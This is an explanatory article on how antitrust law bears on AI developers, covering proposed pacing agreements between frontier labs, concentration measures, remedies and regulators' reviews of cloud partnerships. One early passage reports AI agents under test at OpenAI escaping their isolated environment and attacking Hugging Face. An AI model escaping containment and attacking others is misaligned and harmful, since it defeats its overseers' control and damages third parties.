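# Antitrust enforcement against AI developers and safety coordination between them

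## What antitrust law forbids and why AI safety proposals touch it

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids abuse of market power, harmful mergers and agreements that restrain competition. It bears on AI safety in two ways. Some competition authorities and campaign groups want to use it to restrain the few companies that control most of the AI industry. It may also forbid those companies from working together to make their products less dangerous.

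Suppose three rival developers are each about to release a new model, and each discovers that its model can break into computer systems far better than anything now on sale. They agree to hold all three models back for three months so that software makers can repair the weaknesses first. A safety researcher may call this responsible, since any developer that waited alone would have lost customers to the other two. An antitrust lawyer may call it a cartel, because customers cannot buy a better product that at least one of the three would probably have sold them, and none of the three has to fear that a rival will release first. The good motive may not help much. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive behaviour.

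The case is invented, but people in the industry are asking for something like it. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He pointed to an incident that July in which hundreds of AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wants frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the most capable level) in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development, and in a footnote he raises the possibility of antitrust waivers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight warns its clients that a court could see a pacing agreement (an agreement between rival developers to slow, delay or pause their models) as an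 output restriction, which is an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than each would alone.

### Agreements, single-firm conduct and mergers

Antitrust law polices three kinds of conduct, and American and European law divide them up in much the same way.

Agreements come under section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the US Congress passed in 1890. It makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would cover almost any business deal, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other. Section 1 always requires an agreement. A developer that decides by itself to delay a model has not made one, and neither has Anthropic by promising, without waiting for anyone else, to let outside evaluators work inside the company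 with employee-like access. Holland & Knight note that this part of Amodei's plan needs no coordination between competitors.

The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between undertakings (the EU's word for businesses) and "concerted practices", which is coordination that falls short of a contract. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and "technical development" fits a joint delay of AI models rather closely. A prohibited agreement is also automatically void, so a developer that kept to the pause could not sue to make its rivals do the same. Article 101 allows some beneficial agreements if they meet its own set of conditions.

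A company acting alone can break antitrust law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to monopolise a market or to try to. Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, stresses that size alone is no offence, since a company may grow into a monopoly through a better product, business skill or luck. The offence lies in shutting rivals out by means other than competing on merit. Microsoft lost its case in 2001 because its practices kept competitors from challenging its hold on PC operating systems. The remedy can be drastic. In a 1982 settlement with the Justice Department, AT&T agreed to split itself into several companies. In Europe, Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position but, according to the textbook chapter *EU competition law*, dominance itself is lawful.

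Section 7 of the *Clayton Act* of 1914 forbids a company to buy another if the purchase may substantially weaken competition or help create a monopoly. Because the section covers purchases that "may" have these effects, the government can act on a likely harm before it occurs. The section also covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock, unless the buyer holds it solely as an investment and does not use it to lessen competition. A cloud company that takes a minority stake in an AI developer can therefore fall within the section. Companies planning large deals must notify the government in advance and then wait, normally 30 days. Under the EU's separate merger regulation of 2004, companies above certain turnover thresholds must notify the European Commission of a merger, and the Commission can block it if it would significantly impede effective competition.

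Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, also passed in 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition", which can fall into any of these categories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency the act created, says in its overview of the antitrust laws that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates section 5, and that section 5 reaches some harmful practices that the other statutes do not neatly cover.

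### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

American courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable.

When an agreement is illegal per se, courts hold it unlawful without considering its effects or the parties' reasons for making it. Courts reserve this treatment for kinds of agreement that experience has taught them to expect no benefit from, namely plain agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output.

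Courts apply the rule of reason to everything else. They consider the business concerned, its condition before and after the restraint, and the restraint's history, nature and effect, then weigh the harms to competition against the benefits to it. Marar reports that in recent decades courts have moved several practices from the per se class to the rule of reason, as economists came to understand the practices' possible benefits.

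### Who can sue, and why one promise does not bind the rest

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law in the United States. Both can bring civil cases, but only the Antitrust Division can prosecute antitrust crimes. Under the Sherman Act, a company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss. Prosecutors mostly bring criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC often brings its cases first before its own administrative judges, and it can order a company to stop the illegal conduct. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws.

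Section 4 of the Clayton Act allows anyone injured in "his business or property" by an antitrust violation to recover three times the damage, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. State attorneys general can recover triple damages for residents too. A private plaintiff can also ask a court to order the conduct to stop, which for the three developers would mean ending the pause. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, because private suits depend on the Clayton Act's definition of the antitrust laws, which leaves section 5 out (Collins, 2022, course slides for Georgetown University's law school).

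In *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015), the US government told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that triple damages give victims a reason to bring antitrust suits despite their high cost. Cartel members are also jointly and severally liable, meaning that a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of them. If a court found that the three-month delay had cost business customers $100 million, the award would be $300 million plus fees, and a single developer might have to pay all of it.

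The loss would be hard to prove because a customer would have to show what a model it never had would have been worth. Under federal law, ordinarily only direct purchasers can recover damages. A company that buys access to a model from its developer would qualify, but people who use that company's app would usually have to rely on state law, which lets indirect purchasers recover in most states.

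The three developers could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would cover only the department's own intentions. The FTC is unlikely to act differently, since the two agencies consult each other before opening an investigation, but the states and private plaintiffs would have made no promise not to sue. *Playing Nicely With Others*, an article on relations between antitrust enforcers, cites the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Borden* (1954) for the general principle that public and private enforcement are "cumulative, not mutually exclusive".

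Eleven states sued over a 2007 merger of two school bus companies, even though the Justice Department had closed its investigation after the companies sold one of their operations. States that challenge a merger without federal support rarely win, according to the US paper for the OECD, so the example is better evidence of the risk of being sued than of the risk of losing. Private suits are the larger worry for a pacing agreement. Private plaintiffs bring most civil antitrust cases that do not concern mergers, and they filed 844 antitrust cases in federal district courts in 2014. They have four years to sue, so developers that paused in late 2026 with one administration's approval could still be sued in 2030, under the next one.

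A promise from the US government protects developers even less abroad. The European Commission, the national competition authorities of the member states and the national courts all enforce Articles 101 and 102, and more than 130 competition agencies exist outside the United States. Even if Congress passed a statute that barred every American claim, it would not bind the Commission.

### The layers of the AI industry

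"Concentration in AI" can mean several things because the industry has layers, and a few firms may hold most of the market in one layer while many compete in another.

The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia is the leading designer of the processors used to train and run large models, AMD is a smaller rival, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures for both. The second layer is cloud computing, in which companies rent out computing power from large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main providers. The third layer is the models themselves. In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish capable models that anyone can download. The top layer is distribution, which is how models reach users. OpenAI has its own product, ChatGPT. Google can put its models into its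 search engine and the Android operating system, Microsoft into Windows and its office software, and Meta into WhatsApp and Instagram. Apple decides which assistant comes with an iPhone.

Google operates at every layer, since it also designs its own chips. Elsewhere, contracts and investments link the layers. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a class action that AI users filed against Microsoft in October 2025. The plaintiffs claim that a deal making Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing restricted the computing power available for ChatGPT, and so raised subscription prices and lowered the product's quality. The same lawyers expect much to depend on whether courts treat chips, cloud and models as separate markets or as one. That seems right, because a company's market share depends on how a court defines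 the market, and a firm that looks dominant in chips may not look dominant in a market that covers all of AI.

Observers also disagree about how serious the problem is. Berin and his co-authors think that a handful of firms largely control chips, cloud and models alike. Marar, writing in February 2024, saw a thriving market in models and argued that cloud companies make it easier to enter, because start-ups can rent computing power they could never afford to build. These views are partly compatible, since a start-up that rents its computing power from one of three companies can enter the market but depends on a supplier that may sell a competing model.

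### Two questions

Whether governments should reduce market concentration in AI is a separate question from whether rivals may cooperate on safety. People easily confuse the two because the first sounds like a call for more antitrust enforcement and the second like a call for less.

But a person can answer yes to both. Someone might hold that no cloud company should own a large stake in a frontier developer, and also that every frontier developer should be free to warn the others about a newly discovered way of turning a model against its users. The first view relies on the rules about mergers and single-firm conduct, and the second requires leeway under the rules about agreements. Many people already want airlines both to compete on fares and to share what they learn from near misses. Haydn Belfield of CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies risks to human survival, similarly presented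 competition law as both an aid to AI governance and a source of tension with it in a 2022 talk on his work with Shin-Shin Hua. He went through 14 proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies to show how they could be structured to lower the antitrust risk.

The two answers conflict in places. If one large developer were split into three, any pacing agreement would need two more signatories, and every other developer would have two more rivals to worry about. An agreement among today's leaders could become the kind of closed group that critics of concentration want to break up. Brundage and colleagues, who favour cooperation between AI developers, saw that danger in 2020 and warned against letting a worthy aim become cover for practices that harm consumers. Someone who says yes to both therefore still has to specify which remedies and which kinds of cooperation they support.

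## The case for breaking up or restraining AI companies

Critics of the AI industry think its market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the market, is already too high. They want governments to lower it by blocking mergers, restricting what the largest companies may do or splitting those companies up. These measures are called deconcentration.

### Measuring concentration

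Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly has an index of 10,000 (100 squared), while a market of a hundred firms with 1 percent each has an index of 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 percent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10 percent.

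Suppose five companies sell AI models and hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the market. The squares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, and the index is 2,250. Now the two smallest companies merge. Apart they added 325 points, but together they hold 25 percent and add 625, so the index rises by 300 to 2,550. (The rise is always twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 15 × 10.)

Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the U.S. Justice Department and the FTC presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. The previous edition, from 2010, set these thresholds at 200 and 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The invented merger exceeds the thresholds in both editions, but one that raised the index from 1,900 to 2,050 would exceed only those from 2023.

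The Biden administration issued the 2023 merger guidelines, but Andrew Ferguson, Donald Trump's choice as FTC chairman, kept them in force in 2025 because he thought constant rewriting would damage the agencies' credibility. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reported that an FTC lawyer finds the guidelines helpful for AI mergers because the industry is so volatile. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of that year's third quarter, still relies on them.

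The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Supreme Court has not decided a merger case on its merits since 1975, and the Congressional Research Service doubted in 2024 whether judges would treat a concentrated market as a harm in itself. Economists also dispute the thresholds. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) found that the stricter ones do not seem to catch more of the mergers that help firms coordinate, and that a test based only on the rise in the index might better predict price increases.

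### How the answer changes with the market

Calculating a company's market share requires defining the market first. The agencies often do this by imagining a single company that controls every product in the proposed market. If that company could profitably raise prices by a small amount, typically 5 percent, the market is broad enough. If too many customers would switch to other products, the agencies add those products and repeat the test.

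Suppose that customers of the five invented companies would readily switch to models that anyone can download, and that five other developers supply those models in equal amounts. If including these models doubles the size of the market, the original companies' shares fall by half, to between 5 and 15 percent, and the other five developers hold 10 percent each. The index is then about 1,060. The same merger between the two smallest original companies now raises it by only 75 points, so the merger is no longer presumed illegal.

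A company's market share depends on which products are counted. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the market for large AI models, cites a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. That share alone produces a score of about 9,600 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. But Google's own AI chips are not graphics processors. If a court included chips of that kind, and Google's made up a quarter of the wider market, the index would fall to about 6,000, which is still very concentrated.

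ChatGPT had a reported 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft's products 30 percent and Google's 7 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration of at least 2,470, whatever the smaller firms held. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Counting the two as one supplier with 69 percent raises the minimum to 4,810. Spending shares also leave out the use of Meta's Llama models, which people could download for free.

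The index also does not measure connections between layers. If a cloud company that made no models bought a leading developer, the index would stay the same in both markets because no two competitors would have merged. Much of the worry about AI concerns such connections, so the critics need an argument that does not depend on the index alone.

### The argument in outline

No single author puts the case in quite this form, but its main steps are these:

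1. Frontier AI needs chips, cloud computing, data and a way of reaching users, and a few firms control them.
2. Those firms can exclude rivals or steer what they do.
3. This harms prices, innovation, product quality and democratic control.
4. The companies' voluntary promises about safety do not correct the problem.
5. Governments therefore need to change the structure of the industry.

A person can accept some of these claims and still reject the conclusion. For example, someone who agrees that Nvidia dominates the chip market may see no reason to split up Google.

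### Who controls chips, cloud, data and distribution

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in those companies' hands. The institute repeated the claim two years later in *Artificial Power*. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman find that a few firms dominate important parts of chip production and that three providers dominate cloud computing. They accept that the market for applications is booming, but point out that the applications run on technology that a small group of firms controls.

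Many of the same firms have an advantage in both data and distribution. Google and Meta can reach users through their own products and also train on data from them, Google with YouTube and Meta with Facebook and Instagram. Korinek and Vipra note that companies with a lot of data have also been blocking other developers' software from collecting it.

Competition authorities have expressed similar concerns. In June 2023, FTC staff drew attention to the uneven control of data, talent and computing power in a post on generative AI. In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the European Commission issued a joint statement, which Korinek and Vipra call a rare step. The statement described AI as a technological turning point and named three risks: that a few firms would control the key inputs, that firms with market power would extend it into AI,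 and that partnerships between companies would weaken competition. It also set out common principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Because the statement described risks and made no finding against any company, it is better evidence of what the authorities feared than of harm that had already occurred.

Critics of this view point to the number of developers. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch of the White House spoke of "at least five frontier AI labs". A market of five equal firms would have a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000, which the 2023 merger guidelines treat as highly concentrated. But five firms can still compete hard, and there is good evidence that AI developers have done so.

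In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. When they wrote the first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and Vipra and Korinek described the competition as fierce.

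They relied partly on a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two models' answers, with little other information. The scores work like chess ratings. If model A leads model B by D points, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so users would prefer OpenAI's about 55 percent of the time. They would prefer it to Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1, which had 1,267 points, about 60 percent of the time. Anthropic briefly held the lead in March 2024, Google took it in early August, and OpenAI soon regained it. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

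OpenAI also cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra thought pricing was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which rivals with similar products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. This evidence is nearly two years old, a long time in this industry, but at least five American developers were still among the leaders in late 2026.

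The reply is that developers can compete on models while another company controls what they need to build them. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition between models, but one company supplying chips to all the leading developers. Competition can keep the price of using a model close to the developer's costs, but a dominant chip supplier has a large say in those costs and can decide which developers get chips in a shortage. The number of frontier developers is therefore evidence against the claim that a few firms control the *model* market, but it has little bearing on the claim about chips. Cloud computing falls between the two, since a developer can choose from at least three large suppliers.

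It is also uncertain whether the rivalry will last. Developing a model is expensive but serving another user is cheap, so a developer's average cost per user falls as it gains users. Suppose that a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop and that customers together pay $60 billion more than it costs to run the models they use. The market can support six developers. If the next generation costs $30 billion to develop and that surplus doubles to $120 billion, the market can support only four. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year, but did not claim to know whether costs or expected profits would grow faster from then on.

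They also compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, many of which competed hard and lost money for years before one or two survivors took most of the market. Low prices today therefore do not rule out a monopoly later. The comparison is imperfect, because a social network becomes more useful when other people join, while a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other ChatGPT users. Data from users helps a developer improve its models, but it is not the main source of improvement, and a smaller developer can catch up if each extra batch of data helps less than the last. AI developers may also have a route to monopoly that the platforms lacked. A developer that uses its own best model to build the next one can move faster than its rivals and widen its lead, as long as further progress does not become too hard too quickly.

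### How a supplier could exclude or steer a rival

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025 and signed the joint statement, became known for "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017). In it, she argued that antitrust law focuses too much on short-term prices and so misses the harm a platform can do when it competes with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace for other sellers and also sells its own goods there. A cloud company that rents computers to AI developers while building its own models has a similar conflict of interest.

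Whether the cloud company would cut off a rival AI developer depends on how much money it would gain or lose. Suppose it earns $1 on the computing behind each subscription to the rival's model, and $3 on each subscription to its own. Cutting off the rival would lose it $1 per rival subscription but gain it $3 for each customer who switched to its own model, so the move would be profitable if more than a third of them switched. With several good models on the market, many customers would choose a different one. The rival might also rent from another cloud company and keep most of its customers. The threat is more serious when chips are scarce and other clouds are full, or when a contract ties the developer to one supplier.

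Microsoft's exclusive deal with OpenAI was such a contract. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that Microsoft was also developing competing models. They thought Microsoft could use its position to "strangle OpenAI", but gave no evidence that it had done so. Developers can also seek exclusivity themselves, as OpenAI did when it asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals.

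*A 'Minority Report' on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, makes a respectable case for partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It presents them as an efficient division of labour in which the large company supplies money and computing power and the developer supplies new ideas. Without the partnership, the developer might never have become a rival for antitrust enforcers to protect.

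Combining two layers can also reduce prices. In a simple example, one cloud company supplies one developer, neither has any costs, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. If the companies act separately, the cloud company will charge the developer $50 per unit, the developer will add another $25, and customers will buy 25 units at $75. A single company would charge $50 and sell 50 units. Customers would pay less, and the combined profit would rise from $1,875 to $2,500, because the developer would no longer add its own markup to the cloud company's.

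The benefit looks clear in the example because there is no rival developer. Once other developers depend on the same cloud, the merged company has a reason to treat them badly, and the net effect could be good or bad. A blanket rule seems wrong for this market, since a partnership between a small cloud company and a new developer would mostly bring the benefits, while an exclusive contract between two leading companies could do considerable harm.

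### What the harm would be

Narechania and Sitaraman list several economic harms: high prices and poor quality, companies that favour their own products or copy those of their customers, purchases of promising rivals, and customers who find it too hard to leave. They add that the failure of a single supplier or factory could disrupt much of the economy, that profits would go to a few executives and shareholders, and that a few companies would gain too much influence over politics and what people read.

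The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects that such harms are speculative. Up to 2024, prices fell steeply, Meta gave its models away, and product quality improved quickly, so there is little evidence that concentration has already made AI models more expensive or worse.

The argument about innovation is harder to test because it concerns products nobody built. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks AI might have unseated today's dominant technology companies, and gives an example of how such a company survived an earlier change. When people moved from computers to phones, Facebook was struggling and Instagram was doing well, so Facebook bought Instagram. That loss of competition could not have shown up in prices, because both services were free.

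The political argument does not depend on prices either. Korinek and Vipra consider a scenario in which developers build AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The market for AI would then amount to the entire economy, and whoever controlled the systems would hold unprecedented power. They call this scenario speculative but worth preparing for. It may be the most serious reason to worry about concentration, but it is hard to bring to court because some lower courts read the Clayton Act as mainly concerned with economic welfare. It is also unclear how far a break-up would help, since three companies with the same interest in weak regulation can lobby together almost as well as one.

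### Why promises might not be enough

Frontier developers have made voluntary promises about testing and safeguards. The AI Now Institute argues that these promises cannot replace a change in who holds power, because the public will not be able to hold the industry accountable while so much power stays with a few firms. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that some familiar complaints about AI, such as bias and loss of privacy, may partly result from market structure. Customers who dislike how a company handles personal data can punish it only by leaving, which requires a better alternative.

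But a government that distrusts companies' promises can pass a law without changing the size of any company. Korinek and Vipra see no strong economic reason to exempt AI from the liability, licensing and professional rules that apply to people who do the same work. Critics who cite the failure of promises as a reason for a break-up must therefore also argue that very large companies will weaken or block such laws. Narechania and Sitaraman come close to this argument when they warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as the economy, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. That is plausible, but a company strong enough to stop Congress from passing a testing requirement could probably also stop it from passing a law to split the company up.

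Competition could also make promises harder to keep if developers skimp on safety to get ahead of each other. Korinek and Vipra raise this possibility themselves and accept that governments might one day have to give up some competition for safety.

### The proposed remedies

Structural separation, the most drastic proposal, would bar one company from owning businesses at two layers, such as cloud computing and AI models. Khan made the general case for it in "The Separation of Platforms and Commerce" (2019), drawing on older American rules for railroads, banks and telecommunications. A 1906 law, for instance, stopped railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, so they had no reason to favour their own coal over a competitor's. Full separation in AI would force Google to part with either its cloud business or its models. It would remove the motive for discrimination, so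 regulators would not have to catch each instance. But it would also remove the savings from combining the two layers, and if it covered minority stakes, it would cut developers off from some of their richest investors.

A non-discrimination rule leaves ownership unchanged but requires a supplier to offer similar customers similar terms. American law has long imposed this duty on electricity companies. Under such a rule, a cloud company could not charge a rival developer more than it charged other customers for the same service, and a chip company could not reserve scarce chips for its favourites. The rule could also cover access to models. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra say this put the three companies ahead of their competitors. Deciding which customers are similar is difficult. A developer that orders a hundred thousand chips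 for five years may deserve a discount, but someone has to judge whether the discount is too large. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore discuss regulating rates alongside non-discrimination.

Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. If every developer used the same technical interface, a business could replace one model with another without rewriting its software. Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* combines interoperability with non-discrimination, following the model of railway and telecommunications regulation. Interoperability makes it easier for customers to switch developers but does not reduce the cost of training a model, so it helps existing rivals more than companies that cannot afford to enter the market.

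Limits on exclusive deals would stop a cloud company from requiring a developer to buy all its computing from that company, or a developer from forbidding its investors to back anyone else. These limits could apply only to firms above a certain size. Korinek and Vipra also suggest stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, because the buyer may absorb the acquired company's technology and secrets before a court can undo the deal.

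Other proposals try to help new entrants directly. Governments could create public datasets, require large companies to share some data or research results, or offer "public options", which are public services that compete with private ones. Data sharing can conflict with privacy law, which restricts the transfer of personal data between firms. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could instead bar large companies from using data from one of their businesses to train models in another, which would remove some of their advantage without requiring anyone to share personal data.

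These remedies suit different problems. The evidence of concentration is strongest for chips, but separating cloud companies from model developers would not create a rival to Nvidia. Nvidia's position rests largely on expensive research and a complex supply chain, and fair allocation of its chips and support for other chip designers are more relevant measures. The case for splitting up a model developer is the weakest, because model developers already compete hard and each new company would have to pay for its own training runs. The case for limiting exclusive contracts is better, because limits protect a developer's choice of supplier and would do little harm if the contracts were harmless.

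Governments also have to choose when to act. Narechania and Sitaraman favour rules made in advance over antitrust suits brought after the harm is done. They argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate, because the basic structure of the supply chain is fairly stable even if models improve every few months. This is truer of chips and cloud computing than of models. Korinek and Vipra warn that authorities who regret acting too late against Google and Facebook may now be "fighting the previous war". They also doubt that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes advance rules on very large online platforms, can keep up. By their account, a company must meet the law's criteria for three years before those rules apply, about twice as long as xAI took to reach the top three after its founding.

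## What competition authorities have done about AI

Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union began looking closely at AI companies in 2023. They started with partnerships in which a cloud company invests billions of dollars in a developer and the developer commits to spend billions using that company's computers.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the FTC to make companies answer questions about their business even when it is not preparing a case against them. In January 2024 it sent orders under this section to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. FTC staff reported the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The public version leaves out business secrets, so it often describes a contract term without naming the companies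 that agreed to it.

The main financial terms were already public:

| Partnership | Invested by early 2025 | Developer's cloud commitment | What the investor holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | A share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested | Non-voting shares |
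| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Non-voting shares |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this circular spending, and it makes the investment less risky. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that company's cloud, and the computing costs $2.5 billion to provide. The cloud company has paid $2.5 billion for a stake that would have cost any other investor $4 billion. If the developer fails, the cloud company still owns the machines and can rent them to someone else, as one of the companies pointed out in an internal document. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams decided on its investment and its cloud contract separately, but the documents suggested to staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

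A cloud company can influence an AI developer even if its shares carry no votes. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as new as those it sold directly, which left it little room to compete with its partner for customers.

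The cloud companies also learned a lot about developers whose products compete with their own. One saw its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough to compete. In return, the developers got engineers, help with chip design and discounts sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. These benefits fit the defence of the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, but they also mean a developer could lose a lot by leaving.

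FTC staff drew no conclusion about whether any of this was illegal. They listed three risks: partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder to change cloud provider, and lead cloud companies to misuse what they learned. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) supported the report only in part and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth. Ferguson became FTC chairman three days later.

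The terms have changed a good deal since then. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right too but kept a stake of about 27 percent, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

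Each developer therefore depends less on any one cloud company than it did when the FTC began its study, but the developers now share more investors. Microsoft and Nvidia now back both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with money in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, and it may receive confidential information from both.

### Why the British and European reviews ended early

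The European reviews asked whether the partnerships were mergers at all, and most of them ended there.

The law firm Macfarlanes explains that Britain's Enterprise Act 2002 sets out three levels of control one company can have over another: material influence, de facto control and legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late to review the 2019 deal, because the CMA normally has only four months after a completed merger becomes public. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control, and it decided Microsoft had not. Six weeks before that decision, Microsoft had given up its exclusive contract to supply OpenAI's computing.

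The CMA requested comments on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, opened a formal inquiry on March 4, 2025 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reports that Joel Bamford, an executive director of the authority, said the decision was only about jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health.

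The CMA had already closed three similar reviews in 2024. It found that neither Microsoft's small investment in Mistral, a French developer, nor Google's investment in Anthropic gave the investor material influence. The CMA could review a merger only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger created or increased a combined share of at least 25 percent in the supply of some product or service in Britain. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic met neither condition.

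Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the target has little revenue, as long as the target has substantial operations in Germany. It concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI had no substantial German operations at the time. The European Commission decided in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, which is a condition for review under the EU merger regulation.

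None of these decisions settled whether the partnerships harm competition. Merger law mostly concerns control, and a cloud company can tie a developer to it by contract while holding few votes and no board seats. Authorities could still challenge an exclusive contract under the rules on agreements or abuse of dominance, but they would have to prove its effect on competition and usually could not block it beforehand.

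### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company but had lost most of the people who could build its next model.

Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal. Inflection earned too little in Europe for the Commission to act on its own, but Article 22 of the merger regulation lets national authorities refer smaller deals to it. Since 2021 the Commission had accepted such referrals even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. It had used this policy to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European revenue. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the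 Commission could not accept referrals from countries without that power. The seven countries withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the Inflection case, although it had concluded that hiring the team and licensing the models together amounted to a merger.

The *Illumina* judgment still allows referrals from countries that can review small deals under their own laws. Italy is one of them, and in 2024 it asked the Commission to review Nvidia's planned purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips. The Commission accepted the request even though the $700 million deal was below the EU's revenue threshold, according to Profit's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). It approved the purchase that December. The Commission's power to review a small AI deal therefore depends partly on which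 countries the target does business in.

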